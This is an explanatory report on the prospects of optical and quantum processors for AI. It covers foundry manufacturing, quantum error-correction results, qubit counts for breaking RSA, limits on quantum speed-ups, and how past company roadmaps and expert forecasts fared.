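Optical processors use many of the same parts as optical links, including waveguides, modulators, detectors and lasers, so growth in the link industry could shorten the time processors still need to reach the market. Many foundries now let several customers share a wafer, which means a start-up can have a test chip made without paying for a full production run. SMART Photonics and the American foundry GlobalFoundries plan to open a service in the second half of 2027 that adds indium phosphide lasers to silicon chips. IO+'s *SMART Photonics and GF launch unique photonics foundry*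 (2026) says customers would then not have to develop their own way of combining the two materials. Nvidia's suppliers have also automated the attachment of optical fibres, one of the steps that make optical processors hard to manufacture, and engineers who learn these methods on links can later use them on processors.

But links and processors have different main problems. For ordinary data-centre transceivers, Shekhar and colleagues list faster modulators, better lasers and more sensitive receivers as the top technical challenges. For optical computing, they list scaling up analogue processing, memory access and light loss in components. A foundry that makes transceivers has a reason to reduce light loss, but no reason to solve the memory problem or make components accurate enough for 8-bit arithmetic.

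Foundries may also be unwilling to change their manufacturing processes, because every change puts yield at risk. Shekhar and colleagues expected them to resist changes from customers who don't commit to large purchases, which an optical processor company with a few trial installations can't do. Some designs don't suit a standard silicon line. Q.ANT's chips use lithium niobate, and lithium contaminates silicon factories, so manufacturers have to add the material late in the process or on a separate chip.

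In the short term, the boom in links could slow the development of optical processors. Their developers need lasers that Lumentum and Coherent have already promised to other customers, as well as engineers and investors who can earn a quicker return from links. Better links also make GPUs more useful, which raises the standard an optical processor has to meet.

On balance, the link industry probably shortens the path to market for processors that use standard foundry components, because their makers can avoid the three to five years it takes to build new capacity. Most of that benefit won't come until the laser shortage eases, perhaps in 2028 or 2029. Only companies that already have a processor worth manufacturing will benefit, and current designs still perform fewer operations per watt than a GPU.

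## Quantum processors: factory-made chips, error correction and use for AI

Some foundries that make optical links now also make quantum chips. Customers can already rent time on a quantum computer over the internet, and a few buy whole machines. These machines are useful for research and teaching, but they make far too many errors to run long calculations. The best experiments of 2025 and 2026 suggest that engineers can control these errors. AI might still gain little, because even a large, reliable quantum computer would do ordinary arithmetic billions of times more slowly than a GPU.

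### Qubits and errors

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A *qubit* is a physical system with two states, such as two energy levels of an atom, that can also be in a combination of both, called a superposition. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe the combination. A measurement gives 0 with probability |*a*|² or 1 with probability |*b*|², and it destroys the superposition.

Describing *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ such numbers, or about a quadrillion for 50 qubits. But measuring 50 qubits gives only 50 bits, so most of those numbers can't be read. A quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, and researchers know how to do this for only some problems.

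Qubits are also very sensitive to noise, which causes errors in *gates*, the individual operations on one or two qubits. On large superconducting chips, two-qubit gates fail about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the time (Awschalom, Bernien and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and opportunities for quantum information hardware*). Even at 0.1 percent, a program with 10,000 gates almost never finishes without an error, and useful programs need billions of gates.

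Quantum computers correct errors by joining many *physical qubits* into one *logical qubit*. The laws of physics forbid copying an unknown quantum state, so they can't protect data with copies as ordinary computers do. Instead, extra qubits repeatedly check whether groups of data qubits are still consistent with each other, without revealing the data. A *decoder*, a program on an ordinary computer, uses the results to calculate which errors probably occurred.

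The extra qubits make errors of their own, so the method helps only if the physical error rate *p* is below a threshold *p*ₜₕ. Below it, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(*p*/*p*ₜₕ)^((*d*+1)/2)

where *d*, the *code distance*, measures how much redundancy the logical qubit has. Each time *d* rises by two, the logical error rate falls by a factor Λ = *p*ₜₕ/*p*. If Λ is 2, ten such steps cut the error about a thousandfold. If Λ is 10, they cut it ten-billionfold.

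Companies use the term "logical qubit" loosely, sometimes for experiments that detect errors without correcting them. In *Scalable logical qubits*, Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026) propose a stricter definition. A logical qubit should survive long computations through repeated correction and support every type of gate, and its maker should have a credible way to build hundreds or thousands more. They expect useful work to begin at about 100 logical qubits with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰. Large chemistry problems and code-breaking need more than 1,000 logical qubits with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ or lower.

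### How many physical qubits a useful machine needs

The most detailed estimates are for breaking RSA encryption by finding the prime factors of a very large number. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) assumes a gate error rate of 0.1 percent, a grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, and one round of error checks every microsecond.

1. One run of the program takes about 12 hours, or 43 billion rounds, and uses up to 1,600 logical qubits. That gives about 7 × 10¹³ opportunities for a logical error.
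2. If each logical qubit fails once in 10¹⁵ rounds, a run has a 93 percent chance of finishing without a logical error.
3. Reaching that rate requires a code distance of 25. Each active logical qubit then needs 2 × (25 + 1)² = 1,352 physical qubits.
4. Logical qubits that are only storing data can use a denser arrangement, with 430 physical qubits each.
5. The program stores 1,280 logical qubits, which takes 550,400 physical qubits. Another 131 active ones take 177,112. A work area takes 170,352 more, mainly to prepare *magic states*, the special states that the hardest gates consume.

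The total is 897,864 physical qubits, or nearly 600 for each logical qubit. A complete factoring takes about nine runs, or five days. In 2019 Gidney and a colleague estimated that the same task would take 20 million qubits and eight hours.

Other estimates are much lower because they assume different hardware.

| Source | Task | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
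| Gidney | Factor a 2048-bit number | about 900,000 | about 5 days | Fixed grid, 1-microsecond rounds |
| Cain and colleagues | Factor a 2048-bit number | about 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond rounds |
| Cain and colleagues | Break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key | about 26,000 | about 10 days | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond rounds |
| *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* | Energy of the FeMoco molecule | 6,808 | 23.6 hours | Qubits that resist one of the two main types of error |

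Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, save qubits by packing more than 1,000 logical qubits into one shared block. This requires connections between distant qubits, which is practical if lasers can move the atoms. The paper is purely theoretical, and several of its authors work for a company that plans to build such machines. It assumes each round takes one millisecond, but a recent experiment took several. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) is also a design study.

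Superconducting qubits sit at fixed places on a chip, so they can't easily use the same method. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), designs with about 100,000 superconducting qubits rely on long-range connections that nobody has demonstrated in such devices. The paper considers a simple grid of half a million qubits the more feasible way to break an elliptic-curve key. Current processors have at most a few hundred qubits, so breaking a key would take about 20 to several thousand times as many, depending on the estimate.

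### Ratings from two chatbots

In their review for *Science* in December 2025, Awschalom and colleagues compared the TRLs of six kinds of quantum hardware. They took the ratings from ChatGPT and Gemini, as an outside view that combined many sources. The approximate ratings for computing were:

| Platform | What serves as the qubit | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | A circuit containing Josephson junctions | 6–8 |
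| Trapped ions | A charged atom held by electric fields | 6–7 |
| Neutral atoms | An atom held by a focused laser beam | 4–6 |
| Photonics | A particle of light | 4–6 |
| Quantum dots | An electron trapped in a semiconductor | 3–5 |
| Spin defects | An electron or nucleus at a flaw in a crystal | 3–4 |

This is a weak way to measure readiness. A chatbot can't inspect a machine, so its answer depends on what people have written, including company announcements. Agreement between the two chatbots is limited evidence because they learned from much of the same text. The reviewers treat the ratings as a guide to which platforms are ahead. An absolute rating would require knowing what counts as a prototype and where it has to operate, and both depend on applications that are still uncertain.

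They also warn that a high TRL can describe a very limited machine. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 was a commercial product with a high TRL, but it had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion. Today's cloud quantum computers also have a high TRL as tools for research and education. For running programs with billions of gates, even the leading platforms are probably closer to TRL 4, because their makers have demonstrated the necessary parts only separately or at small scale.

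Researchers demonstrated one of the first two-qubit gates with trapped ions in 1995, and 31 years later quantum computing is still a laboratory technology without volume production.

### Chips from commercial factories

PsiQuantum has published some of the most detailed manufacturing results. Each of its qubits is a photon that can take either of two paths on a chip, and the two paths are the qubit's two states. *A manufacturable platform for photonic quantum computing* (Alexander, Bahgat and colleagues, 2024) describes chips that GlobalFoundries made on 300 mm wafers in a high-volume factory. PsiQuantum added a superconducting layer to an existing silicon photonics process so that one chip could create, steer and detect single photons. The resulting process includes more than 20 lithography layers.

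| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing and measuring one qubit | 99.98% |
| Sending a qubit to another chip through 42 metres of fibre | 99.72% |
| Interference between photons from two sources | 99.50% |
| Fusion, a joint measurement that links two qubits | 99.22% |

These percentages count only the photons that arrived. In the interference test, the detectors registered at most about 26 percent of the photons they should have. PsiQuantum's error-correction scheme can tolerate a loss of about 10 percent over a photon's lifetime, so the loss was several times too high.

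The team concluded that the basic chips were not good enough for a useful computer, and developed better parts in separate manufacturing processes. Its improved fibre connection loses about 2.7 percent of the light, and the part of a fast switch that shifts the light's phase loses about 2.3 percent. The median improved detector misses 1.1 percent of photons. Even with these parts, losses along a photon's path can quickly use up the allowance. A path through two switches and one fibre, with a connection at each end, would lose 10.6 percent of photons, including those the detector misses.

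Nobody had yet combined all these parts into one system. Each light source produces a photon only some of the time, so the computer needs many sources and a network of fast switches to select one that has just produced a photon. PsiQuantum had shown a single two-way switch and listed the larger networks among its remaining challenges. It also needed a repeatable way to attach fibres with such low losses.

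The Canadian company Xanadu also computes with light, and is working with the foundry Tower on a manufacturing process suited to its chips. This suggests that a second large foundry is willing to adapt its process for a quantum customer, but the companies don't appear to have published a yield for the new process. Xanadu's Aurora machine, described in *Nature* in 2025, links 35 photonic chips across four server racks but has only 12 qubits. Its main obstacle, too, is lost light.

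Superconducting qubits use Josephson junctions, the same type of component that IBM tried and failed to turn into an ordinary computer in the 1980s. In 2024 the Belgian research centre imec reported making superconducting qubits on a 300 mm pilot line. These qubits held their state for more than 100 microseconds, about as long as qubits made with laboratory methods and long enough for a few thousand gate operations. IBM now makes quantum processors on 300 mm wafers in Albany, at the centre that tested one of ASML's first EUV machines.

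Silicon quantum dots are the qubits most similar to ordinary transistors. Laboratories reached 99 percent accuracy for one- and two-qubit gates in 2022, and Awschalom and colleagues report that a later group matched this with devices made in a 300 mm foundry. But each device had only two qubits, and an error rate of 1 percent is ten times the rate Gidney assumes. The result shows that a factory can make good individual devices, but a large processor needs thousands that all work together.

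### Error correction in 2025 and 2026

Google published a major error-correction result in *Nature* in 2025, using its Willow processor. The chip has 105 superconducting qubits, enough for one logical qubit of distance 7. Each increase in distance, from 3 to 5 and from 5 to 7, cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. The logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. But *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) points out that the experiment only stored a qubit and performed no logical operations, and that the decoder for the main distance-7 result ran after the experiment.

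In October 2026, the company Quantinuum reported a much steeper fall in errors on Helios, its trapped-barium-ion processor. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored logical qubits of distance 3, 5 and 7, which used 13, 37 and 73 physical qubits. The error rates per round were about 550, 38 and 5 in a million, so each increase in distance reduced errors roughly twelvefold.

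Part of the improvement came from dealing with *leakage*, in which an ion enters an energy level that represents neither 0 nor 1 and can then spread errors to its neighbours. The researchers used lasers to return leaked ions to the right levels, and regularly swapped each data qubit with a fresh one. The laser step alone cut the distance-5 error rate by a factor of eight.

Extrapolating both results to the error rate that Gidney requires shows how much the steeper fall matters.

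| | Google's Willow | Quantinuum's Helios |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in errors per step (Λ) | 2.14 | about 12 |
| Error per round at distance 7 | about 1,400 in a million | about 5 in a million |
| Distance needed for 10⁻¹⁵ | about 81 | about 25 |
| Physical qubits per logical qubit | about 13,000 | about 940 |
| Time per round | about 1 microsecond | several milliseconds |

The extrapolation to 10⁻¹⁵ is long, and nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far. The Quantinuum figure for distance 7 is based on three failures in 29,000 runs. Google's team has also seen rare bursts of errors, about one an hour in a simpler code, that short experiments would miss.

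The main disadvantage of ions is that they are slow. At three milliseconds per round, 43 billion rounds would take about four years instead of 12 hours. A program designed for ions would need fewer rounds, because any two ions can interact directly, but it would probably still take far longer than 12 hours.

Lavasani and colleagues also ran logical gates on pairs of distance-5 qubits, with an error rate of about 70 in a million per operation. These were *Clifford gates*, a limited set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. A useful quantum program needs at least one other type of gate, which usually relies on magic states.

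Experiments with neutral atoms have gone further in this respect. Cain and colleagues cite one that ran every type of logical gate with error correction on a system of up to 500 atoms. Its physical error rate was about half the threshold, so Λ was close to Google's. Another group has trapped 6,100 atoms but has not yet computed with them. Of these groups, Google has the fastest machine, Quantinuum has the lowest error rate, and the atom groups have the widest range of gates, but no machine combines all three strengths.

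### Cooling, wiring, control and decoding

Even if a factory could make perfect qubit chips, much of the computer would still have to be built. Superconducting qubits must be kept within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero in a dilution refrigerator. Each qubit currently needs one to three wires, and Awschalom and colleagues estimate that a commonly available refrigerator has room for 1,000 to 10,000 qubits with their wiring. Gidney's machine would need roughly 90 to 900 such refrigerators and links that carry quantum states between them.

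Size is another constraint. A superconducting qubit takes up about a square millimetre, so 900,000 of them would cover nearly a square metre, or about 13 whole 300 mm wafers. Quantum dots are far smaller, but that makes it harder to connect a wire to each one without disturbing the others.

Qubits made from atoms or ions are naturally identical and don't need such extreme cooling, but they do need lasers and a high vacuum. A single microscope could perhaps hold 100,000 atoms, each in its own beam. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) uses a more conservative 10,000 atoms per module. At that size, a computer with 500,000 atoms would need at least 50 modules, which would have to exchange quantum states with few errors.

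Engineers also have to calibrate the machine. Manufactured qubits differ slightly from one another, and even identical atoms sit in slightly different laser beams, so engineers must find the right control signals for every qubit and for each pair that interacts. They then have to adjust those signals as the equipment drifts. Machine learning already helps with this.

Decoding has to happen in real time because some gates depend on the results of earlier measurements. If a decoder takes two microseconds to process each microsecond of data, the backlog keeps growing. In Gidney's machine, perhaps half of the physical qubits would produce a measurement result every microsecond, or about 450 billion bits a second in total. He assumes the control system can react within 10 microseconds.

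Slower quantum computers give decoders more time to process each round of data. Lavasani and colleagues trained two neural networks to decode the Helios data. Each took a few hundred microseconds per round, about a tenth of the time the ions took to produce that round. The networks were somewhat less accurate than the best conventional decoder, which was generally too slow for live use. All the decoding took place after the data had been collected, so the timing tests show only that live decoding is feasible.

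### What a working machine could do for AI

Suppose that engineers solve all of these problems. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) compare an imagined future quantum computer with a single chip similar to Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. The quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits that can all operate at once, and each gate takes 10 microseconds. The comparison deliberately favours the quantum computer. The three researchers did the work while at Microsoft, which is developing quantum computers, so they had little reason to be pessimistic.

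The first problem is that quantum computers load data slowly. If the machine needs only one gate for each bit, 10,000 qubits can take in a billion bits a second, while the GPU can read 10 trillion. Loading a terabyte would take the GPU less than a second and the quantum computer more than two hours, and the training text for a large language model can run to tens of terabytes. Measurement also destroys the quantum state, which cannot be copied, so the computer may have to load the same data again for every run.

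This bottleneck undermines some of the most impressive theoretical results. A quantum computer can solve certain large systems of linear equations exponentially faster than an ordinary one, but only if it doesn't have to read the equations from a database and the user needs just a few facts about the solution. Neural networks have billions of weights that come from training data, and no short formula can generate them, so a quantum computer would have to load them.

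Quantum gates are also slow. Multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers takes about 200 steps, or two milliseconds, in the design that Hoefler and colleagues use. Each multiplier, including the equipment that supplies its magic states, occupies about 474 logical qubits, so 21 fit in the machine. Together they do 10,500 multiplications a second. The GPU does 195 trillion, and a specialised chip of the same size could do about 550 trillion.

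To be faster than an ordinary computer, a quantum computer therefore has to use far fewer operations. The workshop report *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, arguing that quantum hardware is unlikely ever to perform basic operations faster than ordinary hardware.

### Why a quadratic speed-up is usually lost

Many proposals for quantum machine learning rely on a *quadratic speed-up*, as in Grover's search algorithm. If an ordinary computer has to evaluate a function *N*² times, the quantum computer evaluates it only about *N* times. Let each evaluation take *M* operations, and let one operation take *t*ᵩ seconds on the quantum computer and *t*ₒ on the ordinary chip. The running times are

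quantum: *N* × *M* × *t*ᵩ

ordinary: *N*² × *M* × *t*ₒ

The quantum computer is faster only if *N* is greater than *t*ᵩ/*t*ₒ, which is about 52 billion for the specialised chip. Even if each evaluation took a single multiplication, the quantum computer would have to run for about two months before it overtook the chip. If each evaluation took a million multiplications, which is very few for a neural network, it would have to run for more than 150,000 years.

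Hoefler and colleagues set a limit of about two weeks and calculate how complex the function can be.

| Operation | Quadratic speed-up | Cubic speed-up | Quartic speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 0.2 | 45,800 | 2.8 million |
| 32-bit integer | 0.003 | 1,630 | 130,000 |
| Single-bit logic | 68 | 12.5 million | 712 million |

The entry of 0.2 means not even one multiplication fits within the limit. The figure of 68 assumes about 2.35 million logic operations a second, the rate that follows from the paper's method. The paper's table of speeds gives a rate ten times lower, probably by mistake, and using that rate would reduce 68 to less than one. Both numbers are too small for a useful function.

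The number of operations allowed per evaluation rises with the square of the quantum computer's speed, so doubling the speed would quadruple the limit. Gidney's newer design makes magic states in much less space. By a rough calculation, about four times as many multipliers would fit in the machine, which would raise the limit from 0.2 multiplications per evaluation to about 3. A machine 100 times faster than the original would raise it to 2,000, which is still far too few for a neural network.

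The calculation also assumes a single ordinary chip, but AI companies use tens of thousands. Adding quantum computers would not make up the difference, because 100 machines running Grover's algorithm in parallel finish only about ten times sooner than one.

These limits apply to quadratic speed-ups. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that a practical advantage requires at least a cubic or quartic speed-up, and preferably an exponential one, on a problem with little input data. They expect the best examples of such problems to come from chemistry and materials science.

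### Simulation as a source of training data

One reply to this argument is that a quantum computer could help AI without running a neural network. Electrons in a molecule follow the laws of quantum mechanics, and their behaviour is hard to calculate exactly on an ordinary computer when many of them interact strongly. A quantum computer could calculate the energies of such molecules, and developers could train an AI model on the results. The input, a description of the molecule, and the output, its energies, are both small.

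FeMoco, the standard test case, is a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms in the enzyme that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. At 23.6 hours per calculation, the cat-qubit machine would complete about 370 energy calculations a year. By comparison, Meta's OMol25 data set, released in 2025, contains results from more than 100 million approximate calculations made on ordinary computers.

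Calculations on smaller molecules would be quicker. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (2026) estimates about 10 million of the most resource-intensive gates for a cluster of two iron and two sulphur atoms, compared with 340 million for FeMoco using an efficient recent method. If running time depended only on the number of these gates, the same machine could do more than 10,000 such calculations a year. But smaller molecules are also easier for ordinary computers to simulate, so exact quantum results would add less.

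A few thousand very accurate results might still be valuable, because researchers could train a model on millions of approximate calculations and then use the accurate results to correct it. This would improve models that predict the properties of catalysts, batteries or drugs, but there is no obvious way for it to make language models better at reasoning or writing software.

### Quantum learning experiments

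In 2025, a group led by the Technical University of Denmark used pairs of entangled light beams to learn the pattern of noise in an optical system. Entanglement links quantum systems so that their measurements are more strongly related than classical physics allows. With it, the group needed almost a trillion times fewer measurements than any method without entanglement would. This advantage is large and proven, but the data came from a quantum experiment, so the result has no direct bearing on learning from text or images, which ordinary computers already store as bits.

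In 2026 researchers from Caltech, Google and other institutions proved that a small quantum computer could perform certain kinds of classification on ordinary data by processing examples one at a time. An ordinary computer would need exponentially more memory to match its accuracy. This partly answers the objection about loading data, since the quantum computer never has to store the whole data set.

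However, the advantage is in memory, which AI companies can buy, and the quantum computer still has to process every example with its slow gates. It would also need dozens of reliable logical qubits. The proof weakens the claim that quantum computers can never help with large data sets, but it doesn't show that they could train a useful model sooner or more cheaply than GPUs.

### Better algorithms

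The strongest reason for optimism may be how quickly theorists have reduced the resources that quantum programs need. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* reports that an older method for FeMoco needed about 10¹⁵ of the most resource-intensive gates. Newer methods need 340 million, nearly three million times fewer, although they use 1,137 logical qubits instead of 111. According to Cain and colleagues, the number of physical qubits needed for code-breaking has fallen by five orders of magnitude in two decades.

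These gains came in problems where theorists already had a very large quantum speed-up and then removed waste from the program. Most machine learning problems have no known speed-up of that size. Hoefler and colleagues also cite a proof that treating the function as a black box limits the speed-up to quartic at best, so a bigger one has to exploit some special structure in the problem.

Algorithms for ordinary computers improve as well. In 2016 two researchers proposed a quantum method for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any known alternative. Two years later Ewin Tang, then a student, found an ordinary algorithm that removed the exponential gap. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* describes a similar case in physics, in which a quantum processor simulated a magnetic material too large for brute-force calculation. Other researchers then reproduced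 the results on ordinary computers by better using the problem's structure.

Researchers continue to find new kinds of quantum advantage. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) describes one in cooling a quantum system to a local minimum, a state whose energy no small change can lower. A quantum computer can do this efficiently but an ordinary one can't, assuming the widely believed conjecture that quantum computers are fundamentally more powerful. Training a neural network also means searching for a low point, but of an error function that ordinary computers can already evaluate quickly. The proof covers quantum systems and doesn't apply to neural network training.

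## Expert predictions and company roadmaps, checked against what happened

Laboratory results don't show when a product will reach the market, so forecasters often rely on predictions from device researchers and companies. Enough of the predicted dates have now passed to show which kinds of prediction tend to come true.

### What seven researchers expected of 2047

In 2022 the magazine IEEE Spectrum asked seven experts what transistors would be like in 2047, a century after their invention (reprinted in StatNano, 2022). The experts expected transistors to remain the most important part of computers, mostly with channels of silicon, germanium or a mixture of the two. They did not think quantum computing would advance fast enough to challenge the transistor by then.

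Sri Samavedam, a senior vice president at the research centre imec, said it usually takes about 20 years to go from demonstrating a concept to manufacturing it. He concluded that laboratories had probably already demonstrated the transistor of 2047. His figure falls between the two medians for the six silicon technologies, 24.5 years from the first prototype and 12.5 years from a late one. The agreement is only modest support, because he probably had some of the same famous cases in mind.

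Tsu-Jae King Liu, one of the Berkeley researchers behind the FinFET, agreed with him. Sayeef Salahuddin, also at Berkeley, thought nobody had invented the transistor of 2047 yet, though its shape might be predictable. Richard Schultz of the chip designer AMD said the transistor might use materials that did not exist in 2022.

The magazine invited the seven, according to CITRIS's *King Liu, Salahuddin talk future of transistors with IEEE Spectrum*. All of them specialized in transistors or in chips made from them. Two worked for AMD, one sat on Intel's board and one had been a vice president at TSMC. Such specialists know in detail why earlier rivals to silicon failed. But researchers who expect the transistor to be replaced are more likely to move to another field, and so less likely to be on a panel like this one.

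Samavedam's prediction was about most general-purpose computing, so he could be right even if optical processors took over matrix multiplication in AI. None of the experts gave a probability, which makes their forecasts hard to score. Specialists have previously been too optimistic about EUV and too pessimistic about high-k insulators.

### D-Wave's early sales

In February 2007 the Canadian company D-Wave demonstrated a 16-qubit machine and called it the first commercial quantum computer. The company planned a 1,024-qubit machine by the end of 2008, but didn't pass 1,000 qubits until 2015. It made its first sale in 2011, when the defence company Lockheed Martin bought a 128-qubit machine for a reported $10 million. Google and NASA began sharing a 512-qubit D-Wave machine in 2013.

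D-Wave's machines were *quantum annealers*, which let a set of linked qubits settle towards a low-energy state. They were built for Ising problems, the kind Lightelligence later used to test its optical processor. They couldn't run general quantum programs, such as the one for factoring large numbers.

The buyers could therefore do research on the machine and on ways of turning practical problems into a form it accepted. Lockheed Martin, for instance, studied whether it could help find errors in complex software. But the buyers couldn't use it to get answers that were otherwise out of reach. In 2014 a group that included Matthias Troyer tested a D-Wave machine on random problems and found no evidence that it gained speed over ordinary computers as the problems grew. Google later reported a very large advantage on problems designed to suit the machine, but better programs for ordinary computers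 could solve those quickly too.

If reaching the market means making a first sale, quantum computing reached it in 2011. Anyone who took that as the date quantum computers would become useful would have been misled.

### Promises about the device

Companies have a fairly good record when they promise a device of a certain size or test score.

| Company | Promise | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
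| IBM | Chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits | 2020 | 2021, 2022 and 2023 | All on time |
| IBM | 4,158 qubits on three linked chips | 2022 | 2025 | Missed; 1,040 linked qubits planned for 2027 |
| Google | A million qubits | 2020 | 2030 | 105 on its Willow chip of 2024 |
| Honeywell, now Quantinuum | Tenfold rise in "quantum volume" every year for five years | 2020 | 2025 | Met in 2025 |
| IonQ | A score of 64 "algorithmic qubits" | 2020 | 2025 | Met in 2025 |
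| Q.ANT | Second-generation optical processors for customers | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Installed near Munich in March 2026 |

IBM (2020) published the most detailed of the early schedules and kept to it for three years. Its 1,121-qubit chip, Condor, appeared on 4 December 2023. Scientific American reported that the company would now try to make its machines more resistant to errors instead of larger.

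IBM planned to introduce a 1,386-qubit processor called Kookaburra in 2025 and connect three of them, according to insideHPC's *IBM Quantum Promises 4,000-Qubit Processor in 2025, Envisions ‘Quantum-Centric Supercomputing’* (2022). IBM's current roadmap still lists Kookaburra, but as a single module for 2026 that tests a logical processing unit together with a quantum memory.

IBM (2026) now plans to build the larger machine in 2027 by linking two Nighthawk r3 chips. Together they will have 1,040 qubits that programs can use, a quarter of the number promised for 2025. However, each chip has 2,034 physical qubits in total, so IBM could also describe the pair as a 4,068-qubit machine. A qubit count is hard to check unless the company specifies which qubits it includes.

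Test scores are more informative than qubit counts, because a company can't raise them just by adding poor qubits. Quantum volume, for example, doubles each time a computer can reliably run random programs that are one qubit wider and one step longer. Honeywell's machine scored 64 in 2020, so the company's target of five tenfold increases meant reaching 6.4 million. The machine's successor passed 8 million in 2025. IonQ's score measures the size of the test programs its computers can run, but IonQ designed the measure itself. IBM has also begun to set targets for the number of operations, and IBM says it met its 2026 target with more than 7,500 operations on 120 qubits.

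### Promises about useful work

Promises that a machine will do something valuable have a much worse record.

| Company | Promise | Made | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Beat ordinary computers at some task | 2017 | End of 2017 | Claimed in October 2019 |
| Google | A useful, error-corrected computer | 2021 | 2029 | Not yet due |
| IBM | Simple business uses | 2022 | 2023–25 | First claims of an advantage in July 2026, on research problems |
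| IBM | Starling, with about 200 logical qubits | 2025 | 2029 | On course, according to IBM |
| IonQ | "Broad quantum advantage" | 2020 | 2025 | Not achieved |
| Quantinuum | A fully fault-tolerant computer | 2024 | 2030 | Since moved forward to 2029 |
| PsiQuantum | Production lines ready for a useful machine | 2021 | About 2025 | Useful machine in Brisbane promised in 2024 for the end of 2027 |
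| Xanadu | A quantum data centre | 2025 | 2029 | A 12-qubit machine so far |
| Lightmatter | An optical processor on sale | 2020 | Late 2021 | Results published in 2025; no sale date |

Four promises to deliver an advantage or a saleable processor have fallen due. One was kept about two years late, and three are still open. The table isn't a random sample and may include too many broken promises, since they are easier to remember than kept ones. It leaves out Lightelligence because the company has mostly announced prototypes after finishing them, so there are few predictions to check.

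IBM has kept its promises about devices, but the expected date for a useful quantum computer has moved later. In 2020 it described its Condor processor as an "inflection point", able to support error correction and complex enough to look for problems that a quantum computer could solve more efficiently than a supercomputer. Fortune (2020) wrote that Condor could be the company's first truly useful quantum computer for businesses. ZDNet's *IBM promises a 4,000 qubit quantum computer by 2025* reported that in 2022 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expected organisations to use quantum computers for some simple purposes between 2023 and 2025, such as studying materials for better car batteries.

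Condor arrived on time but did not lead to those uses. In July 2026, IBM and its partners announced results that leading methods on ordinary computers could not match, using a smaller and more accurate chip. In one experiment, described by IBM (2026), a quantum computer took about 15 minutes to sample from the outputs of a specially designed program on 70 logical qubits. The program's design lets researchers detect errors during the run and so set a lower limit on its accuracy. That answers a long-standing objection to such experiments, but no business needs the samples. Another experiment, a simulation of a quantum material, is closer to something a customer might pay for.

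IBM has put the programs and results on a public website where others can try to match the results. Greene (2026), in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*, reports the claims as a challenge to sceptics. It will take time to see whether the claims hold up, since better algorithms for ordinary computers have overturned similar ones before.

IonQ also claimed a practical gain in 2025, saying its computer ran part of a medical-device simulation 12 percent faster than ordinary computers. Even if the claim is right, one simulation doesn't show a broad advantage.

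Some distant dates have held up better. IBM wrote in 2020 that a fault-tolerant computer, one that keeps errors under control through a long calculation, seemed achievable within a decade. It later set a 2029 target for Starling. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* reported that this date and the planned capacity of 100 million operations were unchanged.

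Starling could arrive on time and still disappoint, because even the efficient method for simulating FeMoco needs over five times the logical qubits and over three times the operations that the machine is designed for. Starling's first uses would have to be smaller problems that are still too hard for ordinary computers.

### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

Since July 2024, DARPA has paid experts to check the companies' plans. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative is meant to determine whether anyone can, by 2033, build a quantum computer whose computational value exceeds its cost. A machine that produces $50 million worth of answers but costs $100 million would fail, regardless of how many qubits it had.

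The evaluation has three stages. In Stage A, a company receives up to $1 million to describe a machine and explain why it could plausibly work. In Stage B, it receives up to $15 million to produce a detailed development plan, including the main risks and the prototypes that would reduce them. In Stage C, worth up to $300 million, a government team tests whether the machine can be built and operated as designed.

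DARPA chose nearly 20 companies for Stage A in April 2025 (DARPA, 2025). Eleven had reached Stage B by November (DARPA, *Stage B Selection*, 2025). On 7 October 2026, four of the eleven moved on to Stage C: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ. They joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had entered through an earlier pilot programme. Quantinuum and Xanadu were still in Stage B, and Google was in Stage A.

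The stages don't rank the companies, because the companies started at different times. Google, which has some of the strongest published results on error correction, joined only in September 2025. Joe Altepeter, who then ran the initiative, compared quantum computing to the Wild West because each type of hardware needs its own measures of progress, according to TechTarget's *DARPA quantum computing benchmark test seeks 'utility scale'*.

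No company has passed the final test. Before Stage C, DARPA's experts mainly judged plans, though IonQ says it also shared data from prototypes. IonQ's Stage C work runs until 2029, so a verdict on its hardware may take several years.

DARPA has nevertheless become more optimistic. It started the initiative to find out whether a useful machine could arrive much sooner than conventional predictions suggested. In March 2026, the initiative's director, Micah Stoutimore, said that success by 2033 "now seems likely" (Collins, 2026, *DARPA Launches New QBI Solicitation to Evaluate Utility-Scale Quantum Computing Concepts*). In October, he said the team increasingly expected success by then (The Vanguard USA, *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*).

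DARPA's public estimate is that at least one company will more likely than not succeed by 2033. Its reasoning is that the companies face different obstacles, so one failure doesn't imply the rest. If *n* companies each have an independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

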